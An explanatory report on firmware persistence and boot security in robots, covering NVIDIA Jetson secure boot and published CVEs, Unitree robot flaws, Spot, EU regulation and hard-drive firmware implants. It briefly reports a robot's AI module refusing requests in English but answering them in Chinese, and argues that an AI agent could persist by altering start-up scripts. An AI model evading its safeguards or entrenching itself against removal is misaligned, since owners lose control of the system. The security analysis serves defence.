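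Some of the infected products were similar to robots and edge AI devices. Google also found XCPE in telehealth devices and digital signs. On some devices, Kaspersky found a program that loads Keenadu's modules inside the face-recognition service that unlocks the screen. The service also contained trained machine-learning models. Replacing those models with verified copies would not have removed the malicious code, because it was in the surrounding app, not the weights.

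A camera or robot is poorly suited to television advertising fraud because it doesn't normally run streaming apps, but it could serve as a residential proxy, which needs only an internet connection. A backdoor in a small manufacturer's robot might stay hidden longer than one in a popular tablet, because fewer owners would notice odd behaviour and fewer researchers would have a reason to unpack the firmware.

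## NVIDIA Jetson, a computer used in many robots

A company that builds a robot around an NVIDIA Jetson module has much more control than the owner of a cheap Android tablet, who depends on the tablet's maker for nearly everything below the apps. NVIDIA gives the company this control by documenting the start-up process and supplying tools for rewriting each part of it, but the company has to turn on the main protections itself.

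Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, a September 2026 notice from the security company ONEKEY, lists robots, drones, industrial machines and smart cameras among the products that use Jetson. Some Unitree robots also use it. Recent security notices cover the Xavier, Orin and Thor generations of Jetson modules (oldest to newest). A flaw in NVIDIA's start-up code can therefore affect many unrelated machines.

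### Where each stage sits

A Jetson starts from the boot ROM in its processor, runs MB1, MB2 and UEFI from the boot flash, and then loads the Linux kernel, normally from the main drive. Along with the kernel, it loads the initrd, a small temporary file system, into memory. A script in the initrd finds the main file system, unlocks it if necessary and starts the rest of Linux.

| Stage | Where its code sits | Whose signature protects it |
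|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Processor chip | None needed, since nobody can rewrite it |
| MB1 | Boot flash | NVIDIA's |
| MB2 and UEFI | Boot flash | The robot maker's, if the maker has burned the fuses |
| Launcher, kernel and initrd | Main drive | The robot maker's, if UEFI secure boot is on |
| Rest of the operating system, and the model | Main drive | None in this chain |

The boot flash holds two copies of the boot software. According to NVIDIA, an update from the running system replaces the copy not in use, and the module then starts from the new one. Replacing the other copy takes a second update. After an intrusion, a technician should rewrite both, since either could contain an implant.

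NVIDIA's *Flashing Support* describes Orin set-ups in which the "main drive" is two drives. A small boot partition on the built-in eMMC storage points to an operating system on a separate NVMe or USB drive. Replacing the NVMe drive in such a robot leaves the old boot partition in place.

### What each reflashing option rewrites

NVIDIA offers several official ways to reinstall a Jetson, and they differ in whether they touch the boot flash.

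| Option | Boot flash | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| Full flash from another computer | Rewrites it, if the layout file includes it | Rewrites those in the layout file |
| Boot flash only | Rewrites it | Leaves them alone |
| NVMe drive only | Leaves it alone | Rewrites the NVMe drive |
| Single partition | Rewrites at most that partition | Rewrites at most that partition |
| Copying a cloned system to a board already in use | Leaves it alone | Rewrites the main file system only |
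| Restoring a full backup | Rewrites it | Rewrites the built-in storage |
| Installing from a USB stick | Updates it only if its version is too old | Erases the drive the user selects |

The USB stick is the newest option and the most convenient, because it needs no second computer. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the AGX Orin developer kit recommends it for updates. It is a poor choice after an intrusion because it starts through the UEFI already in the boot flash, so the installation depends on the suspect firmware. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the smaller Orin Nano kit explains that the installer offers a firmware update when it detects an outdated version. Altered firmware with a current version number would not trigger that offer. This is a realistic concern, since the iLOBleed implant in HPE's servers displayed a false version number.

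Flashing from another computer is safer. The technician connects it to the Jetson with a USB cable and starts the Jetson in recovery mode, so that the module receives its start-up programs over the cable instead of reading them from the boot flash. For the newest generation, NVIDIA's *Flashing Support for Jetson Thor* also lists an option that erases all storage devices before flashing. The other computer has to be free of malware, and the layout has to cover the boot flash and every drive in the robot.

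A full backup includes the boot flash, so restoring one made after an intrusion may bring the implant back. The best time to make a backup is before the robot first goes into service, and the owner should keep it where the robot can't access it.

### Who turns secure boot on

The robot maker is responsible for protecting everything after MB1, starting with burning the fuses. According to NVIDIA, the maker lists the fuse values in a configuration file, and a tool burns them into the processor. The SecurityMode fuse then blocks changes to most of the others. The maker can also add a secret key for encrypting the boot code.

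The other half is UEFI secure boot. NVIDIA strongly recommends that makers turn it on while flashing production devices, because the only way to turn it off then is to reflash the device. If someone turns it on later from the running Linux system, anyone with the right permissions can turn it off in the firmware's settings menu.

A maker can burn the fuses without enabling UEFI secure boot, but the kernel is then left unchecked. Enabling UEFI secure boot without burning the fuses leaves UEFI itself open to replacement.

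NVIDIA's instructions treat both halves as steps for the maker, which implies that neither is switched on in a new module. A laboratory that buys a bare module can follow the same procedure, but the owner of a finished robot usually shouldn't. Once the fuses contain the owner's key, the module would reject boot software signed only by the robot's maker, and a mistake could ruin the robot.

The owner can at least check what the maker did by reading the fuses. NVIDIA supplies one tool for this that runs on the robot's own Linux system and another that runs on a connected computer. The second is more trustworthy if the robot may be compromised, because an intruder who controls Linux could falsify the first tool's output. Both tools need more access than many finished robots allow, so a buyer may have to ask the maker and rely on the answer.

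### Why makers leave it off

The most obvious reason is that burning fuses can ruin boards. NVIDIA calls the process "high-risk" because it is irreversible. The tool burns the fuses in the order the file lists them and does not check whether one depends on another, so a wrong order can leave the device inoperable. Some keys in the fuses also require a matching key in the boot software, without which UEFI won't start. For some modules, NVIDIA offers a trial run that does everything except burn the fuses. An undetected mistake in the file could ruin many modules on a production line.

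The process can also stop halfway. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, a developer reports burning the key fuses but not the final SecurityMode fuse. The commands finished, but the fuse was still unset when the developer read it back. A maker should therefore read the fuses on each finished board rather than rely on the tool having finished.

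A small company has to keep its private signing keys safe and usable for as long as its robots are in service, which could easily be ten years. Anyone who steals a key can sign boot software that every robot with the matching fuses accepts. If the company loses the key, it may be unable to update the boot software of robots it has already sold. Orin modules have room for three public keys, so the company can revoke one whose private key has leaked, but only if it burned all three at the start.

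Secure boot also hinders development. Engineers who change the bootloader or kernel several times a day would have to sign every version. Research customers often buy a robot because they want to modify it, but with secure boot on, they can't install their own kernel without the maker's help. Similarly, an owner who wants to clean a compromised robot with burned fuses can reflash its boot software only with images the maker has signed.

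These are good reasons to leave secure boot off in prototypes and research robots. They are much weaker for a delivery or security robot, whose buyer does not want to replace the kernel. A maker can use unfused boards for development and fused boards in the robots it sells, but it then has to make sure no development board ends up in a customer's robot.

### Four published flaws

Secure boot doesn't fully protect a Jetson, because the programs in the boot chain can have flaws. The table lists the versions of Jetson Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for these modules, that fix each flaw. The number before the first dot identifies the release branch. Device makers often stay on one branch for years, so NVIDIA fixes several branches in parallel.

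| Flaw | Public since | Where it is | Class of weakness | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148 | February 2025 | UEFI firmware in recovery mode | Loading of untrusted code | 36.4.3 |
| CVE-2025-33182 | October 2025 | UEFI | Improper authentication | 35.6.3 |
| CVE-2026-24154 | March 2026 | Initrd | Injection of command-line arguments | 35.6.4 and 36.5 |
| ONEKEY's flaw | September 2026 | Initrd | Injection of commands | 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 |

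The first flaw is in the mode technicians use for repairs. *CVE-2024-0148 Detail* (NVD, 2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that an attacker with physical access and no account on the device could load untrusted code. NVIDIA's bulletin named the AGX Orin, and a developer asked on the company's forum whether the smaller Orin NX was also affected. A reply in the thread, *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX*, said the flaw probably affected the whole Orin family because the modules share the same firmware, and advised upgrading to version 36.4.3 in the meantime. That answer was unconfirmed, but upgrading was sensible either way.

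*NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, a notice from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists Orin modules with version 35.6.2 or earlier as affected by the second flaw. Improper authentication means that a program doesn't adequately check whether a user or a piece of data should be accepted. This is serious in UEFI because the later stages depend on its checks.

CVE-2026-24154 affects Xavier, Orin and Thor. According to NVD, an attacker with physical access can pass incorrect arguments to the start-up process, which may let them run code and tamper with data. The fixes in the table cover branches 35 and 36, and version 38.2 was also vulnerable. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) describes a related flaw that left the service that provides the disk's encryption key available for too long during start-up.

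#### ONEKEY's secure boot bypass

The flaw that ONEKEY published is separate from CVE-2026-24154, although both are in the initrd, require physical access and affect the same three generations. Kaiser writes that the two March flaws inspired the work. Versions 35.6.4 and 36.5.0 fixed CVE-2026-24154 but contained the new flaw, so a maker that had installed the March fixes was still vulnerable.

ONEKEY found the flaw in May 2026 during an audit. NVIDIA's start-up script read a configuration file without properly checking its contents, so an attacker could make the script run commands with full administrator rights. The commands ran early enough in start-up to reveal the key to the encrypted drive. Secure boot didn't prevent this because the script was genuine NVIDIA code and started as intended.

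An intruder with the disk key can copy the model weights and may be able to alter the operating system's files. Altered files survive a restart, but erasing the drive removes them. The attack also involves firmware settings in the boot flash, which may remain after a reinstall, so cleaning should include both the drive and the boot flash.

NVIDIA had reproduced the flaw by June 17 but asked for more time in August. ONEKEY extended its deadline and published on September 3, before NVIDIA had issued a public advisory or a CVE number. Branch 38, which serves only the Thor modules T5000 and T4000, had no fix at that point. For owners who couldn't update, Kaiser recommended blocking access to the firmware's settings menu with a password. To protect against more capable attackers, makers should also burn their own key into the fuse that protects those settings, because an attacker can replace settings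 that rely on the default key.

Owners of Thor modules can now move to a newer branch. NVIDIA lists Jetson Linux 39.2.2 as its latest release, with support for Thor and Orin. It does not list support for Xavier, so Xavier owners need the fix in branch 35. Owners of finished robots normally have to wait for the robot's maker to test and distribute the new version.

More updates will follow. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed ten further flaws on November 24, across Xavier, Orin, Thor and the related IGX Thor. The worst, in video-processing software, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

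### The 2018 flaw that no update could repair

NVIDIA could fix all four of these flaws because updates can rewrite the faulty code. In 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched group published a flaw that an update could not fix. It was in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch games console and the Jetson TX1 module. The boot ROM mishandled data received over USB in recovery mode, so someone with a cable could run code before the chip checked any signature.

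Neither NVIDIA nor Nintendo could repair devices already sold, so Nintendo could only put corrected chips in later consoles. Owners of a Jetson TX1 could restrict access to the USB port or replace the module, but no version of Jetson Linux could fix the flaw. The flaw does not affect the newer Orin and Thor modules, which use different chips.

Code loaded over the cable using this flaw was lost at a full power-off, so Switch owners who ran their own software this way had to repeat the procedure at each cold start. To persist, an intruder would also have had to store something on the device that later start-ups would accept. But the flaw gave anyone with physical access to the device a way around secure boot for as long as the chip was in use.

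### How much protection physical access gives

The recovery-mode flaw, both initrd flaws and the Tegra X1 flaw all require physical access. Severity scores treat this as a major obstacle. In version 3.1 of the usual scoring system, the score of a flaw such as CVE-2026-24154 is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

score = impact + exploitability

NVD scores the flaw 6.8 because it assumes an attacker needs physical access to the device. An otherwise identical flaw that could be exploited over a network would score 9.8. Both would have an impact subscore of 5.87, which reflects a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the exploitability subscore is 0.91 for physical access and 3.89 for network access.

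That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm in a locked factory hall. An intruder would have to get past the doors and the staff, open the right machine and leave unnoticed. Employees and contractors can still get in, but there are few of them and the company knows who they are.

This is a poor assumption for a delivery robot, because strangers can pick it up off the pavement. A thief could tamper with it and return it the next day, and it would seem to work normally. A robot in a repair shop is even more exposed, because the technician has a good reason to open it and connect a cable. Strangers have also handled any second-hand or rented robot. In all these cases, the owner should treat a score of 6.8 as much closer to 9.8.

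Attacks that require physical access are harder to scale because the attacker has to handle each robot separately, whereas a network flaw may let one person compromise a whole fleet in an afternoon. But if robots share a password or key, copying it from one stolen robot may give access to all the others, so makers should give each robot its own passwords and keys. An attacker also needs only one robot to steal a model's weights.

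Sealing the USB port helps against a passer-by, but someone with time and a workshop can get around it. Researchers have also shown that briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make some processors skip a security check. This attack needs special equipment and close access to the board.

A robot in a locked room may still be vulnerable to firmware implants, even though the flaws listed above require physical access. An intruder may get in through an ordinary network flaw, such as one in the robot's video software, and then gain administrator rights. If the maker never burned the fuses, little may stop the intruder from changing the boot code remotely.

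There appear to be no publicly known cases of a persistent implant on a Jetson in the field. The notices on these flaws describe weaknesses that researchers or NVIDIA found, and ONEKEY demonstrated its attack in an audit. This is only slightly reassuring, because few robots run the kind of security products that led to the discovery of BlackLotus on ordinary PCs. People also rarely extract and examine the boot flash of a robot just because the robot behaves oddly, so an implant there could go unnoticed for a long time.

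## Unitree robots

A Jetson module is one of several computers in a robot. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, sells complete robots, some of which contain a Jetson. Its robots include the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1, H1 and R1. Security researchers have studied Unitree's robots closely, partly because they are cheap and easy to buy.

An intruder who gains root access to a robot has full control of its operating system, but making that control survive a reinstall is a separate step. News reports about hacked Unitree robots often treat the two as one. Researchers have demonstrated root access on both the Go2 and the G1. There appears to be no published demonstration of control surviving a reinstall on any Unitree robot, although a study of the Go2 suggests that its main computer would do little to prevent it.

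### The Bluetooth flaw of 2025

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses a phone to send it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. CVE-2025-35027 is a flaw in this step. The robot did not check the data properly, so an attacker could hide a command in the data that the robot would run with full administrator rights. Encryption did not keep attackers out because all the robots used the same key, which one of the flaw's discoverers had already made public.

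IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the flaw on September 20, 2025. An attacker could exploit it wirelessly from within Bluetooth range, typically tens of metres. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, which share common firmware, as affected. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, add the R1.

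Every robot has a Bluetooth radio, so an infected one could also search for others nearby and take them over without human help. The discoverers described this as a possibility and did not report an outbreak. Makris was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, so they published their findings before a fix was available. On September 29 Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. NVD's entry lists no fixed version, so owners can't use it to check whether their robot is safe. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but said they would need to hack the robot to really secure it.

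Some attacks work from beyond Bluetooth range. Researchers who spoke at the 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC had used a flaw in Unitree's cloud services to take over G1 robots over the internet.

Unitree's handling of such reports has since improved. It opened a security response centre in November 2025, and Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes prompt and respectful replies to his reports of two more flaws in the Go2. One let an attacker on the robot's network run code without logging in. The other involved altering data in the owner's phone app. Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 in February 2026, but expected to leave the network flaw open in the EDU version, which is meant for education and development, and the openness that lets laboratories program that robot can also let intruders do so.

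### The two G1 EDU flaws of August 2026

Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws on August 27, 2026, this time in the G1 EDU. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that lets an attacker on the same local network take full control without logging in. Its severity score is 8.7 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the other, which an attacker can exploit from Bluetooth range without pairing. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2.

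The Bluetooth attack needed a key unique to each robot, which is a better design than one key for all robots. But Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing check in July. An attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, so the fix may not help owners whose keys someone has already copied.

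The firmware update took longer. The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version when it published its report on August 28. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), dated December 4, reports Laflamme's statement that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. Installing it still makes sense for G1 EDU owners, since the alternative is firmware with known flaws.

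Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two flaws. Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room, so the test does not show how far the attack would spread in a warehouse with dozens of robots. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

The table covers the five flaws with CVE numbers described so far.

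| Flaw | Public since | Robots | Access the attacker needs | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-35027 | September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 and reportedly R1 | Bluetooth range | Unitree announced fixes, NVD names no fixed version |
| CVE-2026-27509 | February 2026 | Go2 | The robot's network | Version 1.1.13, but probably not for EDU |
| CVE-2026-27510 | February 2026 | Go2 | Data in the owner's phone app | Version 1.1.13 |
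| CVE-2026-76639 | August 2026 | G1 EDU | The same local network | Version 1.5.5.0, reportedly |
| CVE-2026-76640 | August 2026 | G1 EDU | Bluetooth range and the robot's key | Cloud check in July, version 1.5.5.0 reportedly |

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another critical flaw in the Go2, published on October 24 with a score of 9.4. The flaw affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, so robots running 1.1.13 may be safe.

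### What researchers mean by "persistent"

All these flaws concern the first step. Several of the researchers also write about persistence, but they use the word for quite different things.

Laflamme calls his Go2 attacks persistent because someone can run the code again through the robot's handheld controller, but this doesn't put anything in firmware. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could place malicious code in a robot's start-up routine and secretly prevent the installation of new firmware. Such an attack would resemble iLOBleed, the implant that faked updates on HPE servers. However, the published demonstration only restarted the robot.

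Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, ran an AI agent on a G1 to look for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud services. He argues that such an agent could persist by changing start-up scripts, a supervising program and configuration files, and concludes that removing it would be nearly impossible "without complete system replacement". That is too strong if it means replacing the robot. Scripts and configuration files are kept in the operating system's storage, so a reinstall that overwrites all of that storage would remove them, although restarting the robot or deleting a few suspicious files would not.

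Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could replace the G1's onboard vision models or plant a backdoor in them. The owner might never notice a slightly altered model, but it is an ordinary file, so a clean reinstall restores the original.

#### Reinfection after a reinstall

An infection that spreads wirelessly is easy to mistake for a firmware implant. Suppose a laboratory has five G1 robots, all infected through Bluetooth. A technician fully reinstalls the old, vulnerable firmware on one of them and puts it back beside the others. Within minutes, a neighbouring robot infects it again. The technician sees the malicious code return and may conclude that it sits in the boot code, even though the reinstall removed it.

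To distinguish persistence from reinfection, the technician can start the cleaned robot out of radio range of the others and without a network connection. If the code comes back, it survived the cleaning somewhere inside the robot. If it doesn't, reinfection is more likely, although an implant with delayed activation or one that needs a network connection could also remain inactive. Either way, the laboratory should switch off all five robots, clean and update them one at a time, and bring them back together only after all five are done.

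An attacker who can easily reinfect a robot through an open flaw also has less reason to do the extra work of building a firmware implant that survives a reinstall. Persistence becomes more valuable as Unitree closes its Bluetooth and network flaws.

### Access to the Go2's storage over USB

The best public evidence on the second step comes from a December 2025 study of the Go2 by Huang and colleagues, most of them at Shandong University. They recorded Bluetooth and network traffic, decompiled the phone app, sent altered requests to Unitree's cloud services and examined the robot's USB and debugging ports.

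They found ten weaknesses. Five concerned wireless set-up and network access, including a default login password that was the same on every robot. Four concerned the AI module, the phone app and cloud accounts. For instance, the AI module refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese.

The tenth weakness matters most for persistence. The processor on the Go2's main board, made by the Chinese company Rockchip, has a USB mode that gives direct access to the board's storage. The researchers could use this mode to copy every partition without a password, including the bootloader, the Linux kernel, the recovery system, the main file system and the user's data. They report that it can also be used to write to the storage and that the robot does not enforce secure boot, so an attacker could install an altered system that persists. In their view, this makes it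 "impossible" for owners to check whether the robot's software is intact.

#### How strong the evidence is

The study shows the output of the copying process, which is good evidence that the storage can be read. The evidence that it can be written is weaker. Huang and colleagues state that writing works but do not describe a test in which they altered the boot code and restarted the robot. They also did not test whether an implant would survive a reinstall.

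This gap matters because a device with secure boot may also store altered code but block it from running at startup. Only a successful boot with altered boot code would prove that the Go2 doesn't block it.

Laflamme's work offers partial support. In October 2025, he and a colleague used recovery software from a hobbyist community to install version 1.1.7 on their Go2, because that version let them in through the 2025 Bluetooth flaw. The robot ran it, which suggests the robot lacks effective protection against old, vulnerable versions. But the boot code in that version may have been Unitree's own, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would also start altered boot code.

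#### What a reinstall would reach

The partitions that Huang and colleagues copied from the Go2's main board include both the bootloader and the operating system, so an owner can replace both by rewriting all of that storage. A Jetson, by contrast, keeps its early boot code on a separate flash chip. A factory reset or an update through the phone app may rewrite much less of the Go2's storage and may leave the bootloader or the recovery system unchanged.

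Even a full rewrite covers only the main board. The Jetson module in some Go2 robots has its own boot code, and the motor controllers and sensors have their own firmware.

#### Whether the owner can verify the software

"Impossible" is slightly too strong, because an owner can use the same USB access as an attacker. The owner could copy a partition *r* from the robot, obtain the official copy *m* of the same version, and check whether

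H(*r*) = H(*m*).

This is difficult in practice because the owner needs a trustworthy copy of *m*, or at least its hash, from Unitree. The comparison works only for partitions that are identical on every robot, which excludes the user's data. It is also valid only if *r* is what the storage really contains. If the USB mode depends on the bootloader in that storage, an altered bootloader could send back a copy of the original. Most owners therefore have no realistic way to verify a Go2, even if a well-equipped laboratory does.

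Huang and colleagues recommend secure boot, a check on who may rewrite the storage, and protection against rollback to old firmware versions. Owners cleaning an infected robot would then depend on Unitree for signed images, so Unitree would need to make those images easy to get.

### Why the G1 still received a good rating

Mayoral-Vilches' assessment of the G1, published three months before the Go2 study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He rated the robot's security "B+" and called its architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far.

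He took a G1 apart, examined its files, observed its network traffic and tried to break the encryption on its configuration files. One layer of that encryption used the same key in every G1, and he recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds. Another layer depended on the hardware of the individual robot and withstood more than 500 attempts. The robot also generated new login credentials each time it started, which avoids a fixed password like the one Huang and colleagues found on the Go2.

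The rating is partly a comparison with other robots. Mayoral-Vilches compares the G1 with an industry average that, in his view, lacks encrypted configuration files and several layers of defence. A robot can be well above that average and still have serious flaws. The comparison is also too generous in places. He credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, although the assessment found a fixed key.

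More importantly, the G1 earned its rating for encryption and a password system that operate after the robot has started, whereas the Go2 finding concerns the storage from which the robot starts. Mayoral-Vilches discusses secure boot only as a general concern about the G1's Rockchip processor, for which he found little public documentation. He does not report testing whether the G1 would run altered boot code.

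They also tested different robots, the Go2 and the G1. Both have Rockchip processors, and NVD describes their firmware as two branches of the same original code, so the G1 may well share the Go2's weakness. But Unitree could have configured the start-up process differently on the G1, which is more expensive. Until someone publishes a test, neither the "B+" nor the Go2 study establishes whether the G1 checks its boot code.

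### Boston Dynamics' Spot

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys 130 publications and compares six commercial platforms. The Go2 and B2 are comparable to Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics. Each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree's robots have had credentials that work across the whole fleet.

Spot's individual keys are an advantage because they would make an attack like the 2025 Bluetooth one much harder to spread between robots.

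However, it is not evidence about firmware integrity. A robot may start altered boot code even if it has its own key, and sharing a key with the whole fleet does not prevent it from verifying every stage of its start-up. Sabouri's comparison also rests on public documents and disclosed flaws, and he warns that it may not reflect what the companies have built. Boston Dynamics may protect Spot's firmware better than its documents show, or the protection may have unpublished flaws. Cheap robots also attract more researchers, so a longer list of known flaws does not by itself mean that Unitree's robots are less secure.

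A buyer who cares about persistence should therefore ask both companies whether each computer in the robot verifies its first rewritable code, whether it rejects old versions with known flaws, and whether the owner can obtain clean images and check them independently. An outside test of a purchased robot would be better evidence than the companies' answers, but few buyers can afford to have a Spot tested.

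### No confirmed implant in the field

As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an implant below the operating system on a robot in the field from any maker, including Unitree.

Confirmed attacks of any kind on such robots are scarce. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey by Surve and colleagues, which found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. More recently, CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) noted that the G1's Bluetooth flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and OffSeq listed the Go2 flaw of October 2026 as not known to be exploited.

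On December 2, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical access to the hardware. Of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots, 127 had a confirmed fix. INCIBE reported no solution for three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use.

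The low number of hardware weaknesses is weak evidence that the firmware is secure, because testing a boot chain, unlike testing a network service, means opening an expensive robot and perhaps ruining it. The database also doesn't record whether anyone has exploited the weaknesses it lists.

The lack of known cases does not prove that no robot contains an implant. Cisco's firewalls with secure boot also seemed untouched until CISA's network monitoring exposed intruders on one. Few robot owners have anyone monitoring their robots' traffic like this, and a Go2 owner who became suspicious would have no official list of hashes to check against. Such implants are probably rare, since easier attacks are available.

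### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require

Robot makers have so far been largely free to decide how much of this protection to provide. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, changes this for most products that connect to a network or another device. It covers robots sold in the EU even if the maker is based elsewhere, and importers may sell only products that comply. Products made exclusively for defence or national security are exempt.

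Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This reporting duty covers even robots they sold before the regulation existed. The regulation's remaining requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

From that date, a maker must protect the robot's programs, settings and commands against changes the user has not authorized, and the robot must report when they have been corrupted. The maker chooses the measures after assessing the product's risks. The regulation doesn't specifically require secure boot, but a maker would have trouble justifying a robot that runs any boot code written to its storage. Because the rule allows changes the user has authorized, owners of research robots could still install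 their own software.

Makers will also have to:

- sell the robot without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- let the user reset it to its original state
- provide security updates, installed automatically by default where that is appropriate, and distribute them securely
- support the product for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use it for less time
- give researchers a contact for reporting flaws, and publish information about flaws once they have fixed them

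Several of these duties address problems in the Unitree cases. A maker could no longer lawfully ignore reports, as Unitree did in the summer of 2025, and owners should be able to find out which version fixes a flaw. Using the same key across a whole fleet, when anyone can look it up, would be hard to reconcile with the ban on known exploitable flaws.

The right to a reset offers limited protection against implants. A reset that restores the operating system but not the bootloader may be enough for an ordinary user who wants to sell the robot, but it would not remove an implant in the boot code. The protection will depend largely on the technical standards that spell out the requirements and on how strictly authorities check compliance, because makers of most ordinary products are allowed to assess their own.

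Robots sold in the EU before December 11, 2027 do not have to meet the new design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A Go2 or G1 bought today could therefore remain in use for years without the integrity protection required in one sold after the deadline. A buyer who can't wait can ask for the same protections in the purchase contract, including a support period and access to clean firmware images.

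## Peripheral controllers: hard drives, webcams and a LiDAR sensor

A part attached to a robot's main computer can still run an intruder's code even when everything on the computer itself, from the boot flash to the AI model, is clean. There is no known case in a robot, so the evidence comes from a hard-drive implant that spies used against PCs, webcams that researchers altered, and a LiDAR sensor that a university team modified with the maker's help.

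### Why the main computer accepts what a part reports

Kaspersky (2015) describes a hard drive's control chip as "a small computer by itself". Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, reverse-engineered a commercial drive and found an ARM processor, a first start-up program in read-only memory and a small flash chip. The main part of its firmware was on the magnetic disks, in a reserved area that users can't access, so formatting the drive from the main computer doesn't overwrite the firmware.

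To read data, the main computer sends the drive a block number and receives that block's contents. Altered firmware can return different data in the same format, and the computer can't compare it with what is stored because it has no other way to read the disk. Zaddach and colleagues write that computers "implicitly trust hard disks" for this reason. Their altered drive was also hard to detect by its speed. It wrote 37.57 megabytes per second, compared with 37.91 for the original, a difference of less than 1 percent and smaller than the one caused by changing the cable.

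Newer drives raise the same problem. For *Pandora's Box in Your SSD*, Wertenbroek and Dassatti (2024) built a malicious NVMe device to challenge the assumption that storage hardware is trustworthy. Many Jetson robots keep their operating system on an NVMe drive.

The computer can check data that was signed before it was written to the drive. If the drive substitutes an altered kernel, the signature check fails, provided secure boot is on and the computer runs the same copy it checked. The computer can't check a sensor's measurements this way because each one is new, so there is no known correct hash to compare it with.

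### The Equation Group's hard-drive implant

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a spying group that had been active since at least 2001. The group had more than 500 known victims in over 30 countries, among them governments, telecommunications companies and nuclear researchers. Kaspersky found that two of the group's malware platforms for Windows each contained a module for rewriting hard drive firmware, so the intruders could install a firmware implant from a PC they already controlled, without physical access to the drive.

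If the file timestamps are genuine, the modules date from 2010 and 2013. The older one could rewrite the firmware on six categories of drive and the newer one on twelve, from makers including Western Digital, Seagate, Samsung and Toshiba. The modules also gave the group's other malware access to hidden storage on the drive, which would survive formatting and an operating system reinstall.

Kaspersky found only "a few victims" of these modules and thinks the group kept them for its most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances.

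#### What Kaspersky did not establish

The altered firmware's purpose is less clear. Kaspersky attributed "extreme persistence" to it in a technical report, but wrote in an explanation for general readers that its functions "remain unknown". According to Kaspersky, the firmware could theoretically reinfect the drive's boot area and so take over a newly installed operating system. Kaspersky had good evidence that the group could replace drive firmware and hide data, but it did not publish a case in which a drive reinfected a clean PC.

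Kaspersky also didn't name a country. Reuters' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough US spying programme* (2015) attributed the work to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. A former NSA employee told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct. Another former intelligence operative confirmed that the agency had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but didn't know which operations used it. The NSA declined to comment.

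A leaked document supports this attribution. *IRATEMONK* (Schneier on Security, 2014), published a year before Kaspersky's report, reproduces an NSA catalogue entry for an implant in hard-drive firmware. The entry lists drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four brands that Kaspersky's older module covers. These brands were so common that the match alone proves little. But the catalogue also mentions a tool whose code name begins with "STRAIT", and Kaspersky found two code names in the group's malware that begin the same way. Together with Reuters' sources, this makes the NSA a likely author, though there is no official confirmation.

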